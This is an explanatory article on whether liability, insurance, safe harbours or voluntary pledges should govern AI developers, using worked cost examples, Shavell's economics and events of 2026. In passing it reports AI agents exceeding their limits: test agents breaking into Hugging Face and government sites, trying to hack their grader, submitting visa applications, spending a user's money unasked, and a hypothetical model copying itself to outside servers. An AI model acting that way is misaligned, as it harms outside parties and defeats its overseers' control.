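# Industry views on using liability, insurance and safety incentives, rather than the free market alone, to manage AI risk

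## What incentive-based and free-market approaches to AI risk mean

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm that other people bear. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental AI agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a newspaper reporter's money on eggs without his permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes this incident and lists a much more serious case, a lawsuit that blames the chatbot company Character.AI for a teenager's suicide. Other accidents, which have not happened yet, could cost billions. Companies, investors, insurers and governments disagree about what should make AI developers careful, and most of their answers fit one of three approaches.

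The **free-market approach** leaves safety to customer demand, contracts, competition and reputation, with no new legal duties or financial requirements. A bank that wants a reliable chatbot will pay more for one, and a developer whose product embarrasses its customers will lose business. The **incentive-based approach** changes what risk costs a developer, through liability for harm, insurance or rewards for proven safety, but does not prescribe how to build the system. **Direct regulation** requires or forbids specific conduct, such as by requiring tests before release, and a public authority enforces the rules.

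Economists who work on pollution made similar distinctions before AI risk became a concern. In its 2010 guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguished command-and-control regulation, market-based incentives, hybrid approaches and voluntary initiatives. Liability was already hard to classify, and the EPA listed it under "Other Market-Oriented or Hybrid Approaches", alongside rules on disclosing information.

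### Externalities and a running example

The economic argument for going beyond the free market starts with externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, so neither the buyer nor the seller takes them into account. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that people feel freer to risk causing harm when they do not have to pay for it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected loss (the probability multiplied by the damage) from $100 million a year to $50 million, a saving worth more than the safeguard's price. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through refunds, cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation, while third parties bear the rest, its own expected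 saving is $5 million a year. It therefore doesn't buy the safeguard, even if it knows the odds. The safeguard would be worth buying for the developer only if it bore more than 40% of the loss, since 40% of $50 million is $20 million.

A defender of the free market can reply that a tenth is too low, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers a reason. The paper models deployers, the companies that use or resell an AI model built by someone else. Deployers bear costs when a model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the developer invests in safety in order to charge more. In the paper's model, competition among deployers generally raises that investment. However, this incentive depends on the costs that deployers bear. Harm to a bystander who has no contract with anyone adds to it only if something makes the deployer pay for that harm.

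The incentive-based approach would raise the developer's share of the harm from a tenth towards the whole, or else reward the developer for buying the safeguard. Direct regulation would order the developer to install it, so a regulator would have to know that the safeguard exists and is worth its price. Liability requires less official knowledge. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that the state does not have to estimate the expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. The developer makes that estimate instead when deciding whether the safeguard is worth buying. Shavell also noted that liability gives weaker incentives whenever an injurer might escape a lawsuit.

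In his earlier *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) made the general choice between liability and regulation depend on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability alone is a poor fit for a developer that could never pay $10 billion in damages (a "judgment-proof" company, in legal jargon), and regulation alone is a poor fit for one that understands its model far better than any official does. Both descriptions may well apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that neither tool alone reduced risk by the right amount, and that using them together was generally better. That result comes from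 a theoretical model of accidents and doesn't establish how much of each tool AI needs.

### The legal and insurance vocabulary

Most of the liability in this dispute comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation without having had a contract. Under **negligence**, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under **strict liability**, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In the example, suppose the developer buys the safeguard, which leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, and the accident happens anyway. The developer probably owes nothing under negligence, provided it was careful in other ways, but it owes $10 billion under strict liability.

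A developer that skipped the safeguard might also be liable for negligence, though this would be harder to establish than the arithmetic suggests. Under current American law, according to Noema, AI developers are liable only if they failed to adopt a well-established precaution and the plaintiff can prove that it would have prevented the harm. A developer may therefore not be liable for skipping a safeguard that the industry has not yet adopted. Product liability, the law on defective goods, combines elements of negligence and strict liability. A legal system can also use different rules for different cases. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm.

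Insurance moves the cost of liability from the company to an insurer. The company pays a **premium**, the price of the policy, and the insurer pays the claims that the policy covers. An **exclusion** is a clause that removes a named type of loss, so a company whose general policy excludes AI must pay AI claims itself. **Moral hazard** means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. In the example, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million if the developer is uninsured, but nothing if it has full cover at a fixed premium.

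*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that moral hazard is typically worse in policies that cover harm to others than in those that cover the holder's own losses. Someone with generous health insurance, for example, still wants to avoid a broken leg. The paper also says that the wider a developer's liability, the more of its conduct insurers have reason to care about. A developer that isn't liable for harm to others doesn't need insurance to cover it.

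### Four hard cases

Ordinary negligence law looks a little like regulation, because courts decide how a careful company ought to behave. The difference, as Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, is that an authority ordinarily checks compliance with a regulation whether or not harm has occurred, while a court examines a company's care only after someone has suffered harm. The free-market approach rules out *new* duties, so existing negligence law is part of its background, as it is for the other two approaches. A statute that widened the duty of care or made negligence easier to prove would be incentive-based.

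Compulsory insurance is an incentive-based measure, even though a company without a policy would be breaking the law, because it puts a price on risk and lets the developer choose how to build its system. But if no insurer will write the policy, or if every insurer demands the same technical measures, compulsory insurance becomes a licensing system run by insurers instead of officials.

A safe harbour gives a company full or partial legal protection if it meets stated conditions. The "carrot" in Haykel's title is a safe harbour that offers immunity from liability in exchange for steps such as outside audits and disclosures. A company may decline the offer and face ordinary liability, so a safe harbour is incentive-based too, even if its conditions resemble regulations. The choice becomes less voluntary as the liability outside the safe harbour grows. If a developer would owe very little anyway,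 the protection gives it little reason to meet the conditions.

A government's power to block a model is direct regulation, even if the government never uses it. Under strict liability, the developer in the example can release its model without the safeguard and pay for the damage if the accident happens, but it can't release a model the government has blocked, however much it is willing to pay. A law could also combine the two approaches by treating official approval as a defence against lawsuits. The question of whether approval should replace liability or supplement it is one reason the same people can sound friendly to both the market and the courts.

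### Why "for liability" can mean opposite policies

Under these definitions, a proposal about liability is incentive-based if it would change what a developer owes today, and free-market if it would not. Many participants separate the two differently.

Some writers count lawsuits as part of a free market. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general rules of tort and contract are ready for AI as they stand, and uses this to defend "doing less". The policy analyst Adam Thierer has listed remedies that courts already have, including product liability, negligence and breach of warranty. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported his list with approval but conceded that American tort law is expensive, costing $443 billion in 2020 against an estimated $1.9 trillion for federal regulation. Those figures come from the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute and the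 Competitive Enterprise Institute, each a critic of the system it measured. They cover the whole economy and leave out the benefits, so they are little help in deciding whether lawsuits or regulation suit AI better.

Other free-market advocates see lawsuits as the threat. The think tank R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* (November 2025) argues that markets discipline developers through open information and quick feedback, while litigation is slow and secretive and "corrodes" that discipline. It criticizes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would create new grounds for suing developers. But it accepts some liability when defective systems cause tangible injuries, and it would keep generally applicable laws. R Street and Dickinson are therefore closer on policy than their language suggests, since both would keep existing law and reject a new law.

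In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) accept lawsuits by people who have suffered an injury, but oppose new statutes that would let private lawyers sue over any breach of an AI rule and keep the penalties. They view this as regulation carried out by private lawyers.

Gabriel Weil, writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, also prefers liability to regulation for many AI risks. But he thinks existing tort law fails to deter very large harms, and he wants judges or legislators to change it so that it does. Dickinson and Weil could therefore both support liability in general and still disagree on a specific bill. An article in Lawfare gives tort law a supporting role and treats regulation as probably the better choice if only one were available.

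The confusion also appears in official documents. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in protecting children, to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. States could still enforce their general laws against AI companies. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican like the president, had released a draft bill that conflicts with the framework on developer liability, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). In September 2026, the investor and presidential adviser David Sacks contrasted product liability with an approval regime for AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to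 slow down*. Marcus (2026) replied in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that AI needs both liability and regulation.

Leaving the law alone is also a more lenient policy in the United States than in the European Union. According to Haykel, American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability, though that may be changing. In the European Union, standalone software counts as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, according to Constantin.

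### Who "industry" is

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose from strict liability for a large accident. They can also afford to comply with rules that a smaller rival could not, and they would gain from any official approval that protected them from lawsuits. Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to make the government a "liability shield" for them. A frontier developer that asks for regulation may be worried about the risk, its competitors, or both.

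Start-ups can spread the cost of a lawsuit or an insurance policy over fewer customers than large companies can. R Street expects that heavy litigation would leave only the richest companies in the market. A start-up that builds on another company's model might still welcome liability if the law placed it on the model's maker.

Venture investors gain when companies can enter a market cheaply and grow fast, and DHInsights reports that they argue broad liability would discourage investment in AI. Their holdings can give them conflicting interests. Joe Lonsdale, who warns that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, is an investor in Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

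Deployers often have the most direct contact with customers harmed by AI. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible, as Haykel recounts. Deployers therefore gain from safer models and from rules that make developers pay for harm, and they lose if developers use contracts to shift that liability onto them. Some large software companies are both developers and deployers. Salesforce, for example, sells its own AI products, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, prefers lawsuits to new regulation, according to The Business Index's *Marc Benioff Says AI Firms Should Regulate Themselves or Get Sued* (2026).

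Insurers need companies to face some liability, because otherwise few would buy liability cover. Insurers lose money if claims exceed what they priced for, or if one faulty model harms the customers of thousands of policyholders at once. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel at the research organisation RAND whose members thought insurers were well placed to encourage safety through pricing and by requiring documentation, testing and monitoring. One of the four panellists was a vice president of an insurers' trade association.

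Companies that specialise in AI insurance have an even stronger interest, because they have no other business and every new liability rule, insurance mandate or safe harbour that requires a policy would bring them customers. A general insurer can exclude AI and keep selling fire and car insurance.

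## Whether customers, reputation and voluntary pledges make developers careful enough

The case for leaving AI safety to the market depends on four assumptions: customers can judge how safe a model is, most of the harm falls on those customers, a bad accident does serious damage to the developer's business, and rivals do not overtake a developer that takes time to make its models safe. If all four are true, developers already have good reason to be careful, and a new law would mostly add expense.

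### What customers can see and what they can demand

In the running example, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces expected harm by $50 million. Suppose the developer has 1,000 business customers and all the harm would fall on them. Without the safeguard, each customer loses an extra $50,000 a year on average, so each would pay up to $50,000 more for a model that has it. The safeguard costs only $20,000 per customer, so the developer can profit by installing it and raising its price, even if no law requires it.

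Customer demand gives developers little reason to add a safeguard if customers can't tell whether it is there, because a rival without one could claim to have it and charge the same price. In the economic models reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further the maker's care falls below the efficient level. A maker's reputation can often make up for the missing information, but less so as competition increases.

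Business customers are better placed than individuals, because they can employ specialists, run their own tests and negotiate contracts. The best evidence of what they can get is the legal indemnity, a vendor's promise to pay if someone sues the customer over the product. In 2023, artists, authors and the photo agency Getty Images were suing AI companies over copyright, and businesses worried that they would be sued too if they published what a model had produced. In June of that year, Adobe promised to cover such claims against business users of its image generator. Microsoft made a similar promise for its Copilot assistants in September, as did Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. No statute required these promises. Vendors were probably matching their rivals, although they were also hearing from the same worried customers. Microsoft's promise applied only if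 customers kept its content filters on, so it also encouraged them to take care.

Customers can't negotiate over a problem they have never heard of. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI staff had warned of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases, according to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The executives did so months before OpenAI's models began breaking into outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A bank choosing an AI supplier at the time could not have taken the warnings into account.

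### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* separates product accidents, whose victims are customers, from non-product accidents, whose victims are third parties. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more developers buy insurance, though it did not fund the research.) An AI coding agent causes a product accident if it introduces a bug that shuts down the systems of the company using it. In Trout's example of a catastrophic non-product accident, a model copies itself to outside servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

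Market pressure is stronger for product accidents, where the people at risk are also the people paying, than for accidents that harm strangers. If nine tenths of the harm in the running example would fall on strangers, the safeguard saves each customer only $5,000 a year, so customers will pay no more than that for it. It would cost the developer $20,000 per customer, so the developer leaves it out. Better information would not help, because a customer who understood the risk perfectly would still pay at most $5,000.

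The free-market case is therefore strongest for product accidents. Trout's review cites work by Shavell and his fellow legal economist Mitchell Polinsky, who argue that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability for these accidents. It also cites evidence that more liability sometimes does little or nothing to improve product safety. But Trout concludes that market forces provide too little discipline for catastrophes that harm third parties.

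The law professor Gabriel Weil made a similar argument in July 2026 in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which argues for compulsory insurance. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, to certify their products. Weil says this works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a toaster or a lamp are usually the ones it might injure, so they want honest tests. He contrasts this with a rogue AI model that carries out a cyberattack against a company that neither built it nor uses it. The developer's customers may be satisfied with the model, and the attacked company can't put pressure on the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

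Customers asked for the copyright indemnities because copyright owners could sue them. Copyright owners are not party to the contract between an AI vendor and its customer, and Trout lists the copying of protected material as a typical small non-product accident. The indemnities therefore show that contracts can pass the cost of an outsider's injury back to the developer when the law first puts that cost on a customer. If a model causes harm during a test, before anyone has bought it, there is no customer to pass the cost back.

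Several such accidents happened in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. By mid-September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues report that Google made disclosures too, and that OpenAI's models also got into or probed American and Australian government websites.

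Amodei rates the incidents at other companies, including his own, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. He has an obvious interest in that ranking, though he also says that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In each case, the victims were strangers and the models were being tested rather than used by customers. The incidents therefore resemble Trout's example of a non-product accident, but on a much smaller scale. Amodei says the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

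### What an accident costs the developer

A developer might still take care to protect strangers if harming them would ruin its reputation. OpenAI's experience after July 2026 gives this some support. On 25 September the company paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

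Investors were not put off, however. In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither company had yet caused a large loss, so these figures don't show how investors would treat one that had. But they gave developers in September 2026 little reason to think that break-ins during testing were financially ruinous.

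Damage to reputation also spreads to companies that did nothing wrong. Trout compares a serious AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which harmed the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If one developer's accident frightened customers away from AI in general, even its most careful rivals would lose business, and the developer would have had no reason to consider those losses when deciding how careful to be.

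### The race between developers

Even a developer that wants to be careful may worry that its rivals will not wait. Suppose that two companies, A and B, share a market worth $10 billion. Each can either test its next model thoroughly or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. A company that rushes also expects to lose $1 billion from accidents, counting only the damage it would bear itself. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars under these invented numbers, with A's first.

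| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

A earns $2 billion more by rushing than by being careful, whatever B does ($7 billion instead of $5 billion if B is careful, and $4 billion instead of $2 billion if B rushes). B has the same incentive, so both rush and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $5 billion each by being careful. Their rushing also exposes strangers to extra risk, which the table does not include.

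Either of two changes would remove the temptation to rush. If a company that rushed expected to bear more than $3 billion of the damage instead of $1 billion, being careful would pay better in every case, which is what supporters of liability want. Alternatively, customers could refuse to reward speed. A company that rushed would then gain no market share but still lose $1 billion to accidents, so both companies would choose to be careful. The dispute about racing is largely about which of these markets AI developers are in.

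Economic theory doesn't settle whether market pressure makes developers careful enough. The model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that best fits a race treats safety research as a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything. More competition leaves each company with fewer sales to spread that cost over, so companies do less research. But when customers can easily switch between similar products, companies may compete on safety, and may even spend more on it than it is worth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but it models competition among deployers, not among the developers they buy from.

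Amodei thinks competition can make AI developers either less careful or more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and customers sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

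That is a real market mechanism, but the evidence for it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that candidates may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. He also considers the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate", so companies racing to meet it would still fall short.

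Anthropic's commercial success is better evidence that a cautious company can survive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race, even though it has presented itself as the careful company since its founding. Customers may simply have preferred its models. Karpf himself draws nearly the opposite lesson from the state of the industry. He calls a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

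### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable, and proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone.

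Altman agreed on the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues. This roughly fits the payoff table. A company can let evaluators in whatever its rivals do, but it may lose customers if it slows down alone.

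Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Within about a week, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of violating antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. These customers complained that AI companies were being too slow, though four people do not represent more than a billion users.

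On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It has four parts:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- a team with the authority to oversee those controls and prevent models from hacking outside systems
- independent external auditors
- an independent committee of the company's board to review the results

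The accord is not legally binding. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu describes the agreement as a formal version of industry self-regulation and says the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

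The companies have since made some progress. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The government has also become more demanding. In October, an Anthropic model's submission of visa applications during testing prompted the first action by the administration's new AI task force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

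The original accord had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had arrived, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep their commitments.

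### Whether the pledges make new incentives unnecessary

Trump's adviser David Sacks responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Someone who opposes new liability or insurance rules could point out that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and held back a new one without a court or regulator ordering it to, and that Anthropic let evaluators in before the White House asked anyone to. On this view, if developers can slow down whenever they choose, and do so when they see danger, the government doesn't need to change their incentives.

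The weak point in this argument is the timing. OpenAI paused after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and after its executives had reportedly put the release schedule ahead of warnings from staff. The pause shows that the company could have slowed down earlier, but doesn't explain why it didn't. Changing a developer's incentives is meant to make it act on such warnings before anyone outside the company is harmed.

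These companies also faced government pressure, in addition to market pressure. In September, Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republicans blocked them. The accord left room for later legislation. Some of the companies' restraint may therefore have come from fear of the laws that the pledges are supposed to make unnecessary, and it could fade if the companies stopped expecting such laws.

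Some signatories don't think the accord is enough. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it "a start". In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wants existing liability to remain in force, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic may gain from such a law, since it already does some of what the law would require and its rivals might have to catch up. That is a reason to examine the details of his proposal, but his essay still doesn't support the view that pledges are sufficient.

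An unenforced promise leaves the reward for rushing in the payoff table at $7 billion. Auditors could change that if they published their findings and customers left the companies that did badly, though customers would still care mainly about risks to themselves. The audits would also have to be rigorous, and under the accord each developer hires its own auditor. Discussing earlier proposals for private auditing, Weil warned that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

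## How liability could make developers safer, and where it fails

Unlike voluntary pledges, liability makes accidents more expensive for developers by requiring them to compensate strangers they harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable was "the best way to guarantee safety", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

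### How damages are supposed to deter

The argument for deterrence assumes that when an AI system causes harm, the victim will trace it to the developer and a court will award damages equal to the loss. A developer that foresees this will count the expected damages among its costs and buy every safeguard that costs less than the loss it prevents.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a simple mathematical model of this choice. A company spends *x* on care, an accident causes a loss of *L*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, or *x* + *p(x)L*. This total is lowest when the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. If the company pays *L* after every accident, its own expected cost is also *x* + *p(x)L*, so the level of care that minimizes its cost is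 also the best for society.

Courts have a rougher version of this test, the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*. For a single safeguard, *P* is how much the safeguard reduces that probability. In the running example, *P* is half a percentage point and *L* is $10 billion, so *P* times *L* is $50 million. *B* is only $20 million, so a developer that skips the safeguard is negligent. Suppose a second safeguard costs $30 million and would reduce the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.4%. It would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, so the developer could leave it out without being negligent.

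The developer buys the first safeguard only if it expects to bear more than 40% of the loss, so it would not buy it if victims had only a 30% chance of winning.

The developer also has to estimate the risk correctly. If its executives believe an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, they will value the safeguard at $5 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes overconfidence as prevalent in the young, venture-backed AI industry. It says managers' interest in short-term profits can also distort how much care a company takes.

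### Negligence compared with strict liability

In theory, a developer that can pay its debts will buy the first safeguard under either negligence or strict liability. The safeguard protects it from liability under negligence. Under strict liability, it has to pay for accidents even if it has the safeguard, so it wants fewer of them. In practice, courts have to do different things under the two rules.

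To decide a negligence case, a court needs to know which safeguards were available, what they cost and how much they would have reduced the risk. The developer holds most of that information. Courts can instead compare the developer's precautions with those of other companies, but then frontier developers could lower the legal standard by all skipping the same precaution.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case that limits this danger. The court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care, even though tugboats commonly had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The paper concludes that American courts judge companies by reasonable practice, so voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight. (One of its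 four authors works at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.)

Under strict liability, the court only has to decide whether the AI system caused harm and how much. The developer weighs the costs and benefits of safeguards itself. It also has a reason to invent new ones. It has less reason to do so under negligence, because a plaintiff can hardly blame it for lacking a safeguard that nobody has thought of.

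American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do serious harm even when people carry them out carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development similarly. The comparison fits training AI better than using it, because only a few companies train frontier models. More than a billion people use AI, so a court would struggle to call its use uncommon.

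Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If an AI agent hacks a company during a test, the developer is the obvious choice, because the company may never have heard of the model. But if a hospital gives an AI agent access to patient records without checking its work, the hospital could prevent many errors more cheaply than the developer. Strict liability for the developer alone would give the hospital less reason to be careful, unless courts reduced the developer's share when the hospital was careless. A negligence rule gives both a reason to take care, because a court can examine what each did.

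Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a risky model at all. With the first safeguard in place, the model in the running example still causes $50 million of expected harm a year. Suppose it earns the developer $60 million a year before the safeguard's $20 million cost. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it keeps $40 million and releases the model. If it were strictly liable, it would also have to pay for that harm and would expect to lose $10 million a year, so it wouldn't release the model. Shavell argues more generally that careful companies do too much of a risky activity under negligence, because they never pay for the harm that remains.

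Whether strict liability gives the better result here depends on benefits that the developer can't charge for. If the model also helps customers and the public by $30 million a year more than they pay for it, society gains $20 million from its release, and strict liability keeps a useful model off the market. Opponents of strict liability can cite these benefits in response to supporters, who cite the harm that developers don't pay for, but the size of both is disputed.

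Members of Congress have proposed both approaches. Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would hold developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, a standard that resembles negligence. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

### Developers that could not pay

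A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only its $100 million.

Suppose that strict liability applies and the developer in the running example is worth $2 billion. An accident would bankrupt it, so its owners would lose $2 billion and the other $8 billion of damage would go unpaid. The safeguard reduces the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, which saves the owners only $10 million a year on average. It costs $20 million, so they don't buy it. It would be worth buying only if they had more than $4 billion at stake.

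Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a careful company isn't liable at all. A developer worth $3 billion that goes without the safeguard has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an expected annual loss of $30 million. If it uses the safeguard, it owes nothing. The table shows how much the $20 million safeguard would save developers of different sizes each year.

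| Developer's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

The figures for negligence assume that a careless developer pays for every accident, including the half that would have happened even with the safeguard. If courts could identify that half and made the developer pay only for the rest, the savings under negligence would be the same as under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the company's assets, but many AI safeguards cost money.

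A $10 billion accident would not make the largest developers judgment-proof. OpenAI's owners, for example, have a company with a reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion to lose, although that value is not cash and much of it might disappear after a serious accident. An accident of this size would mainly leave smaller developers unable to pay the full damages, but no developer could cover a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars or killed most of humanity.

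Shavell considers several remedies. The government could require companies to have a minimum amount of money, but this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. In his example, a chemical plant's expected harm is about $100,000, but it could cause several million dollars of damage. Courts could make parent companies or shareholders pay, which helps if these owners control what the company does. Criminal penalties are costly to impose but can deter people who have no more money to lose. Compulsory insurance is another remedy, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it too can keep out companies with few assets.

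### Weil's punitive damages proposal

Gabriel Weil wants to charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, after a smaller accident that revealed a risk too large to insure.

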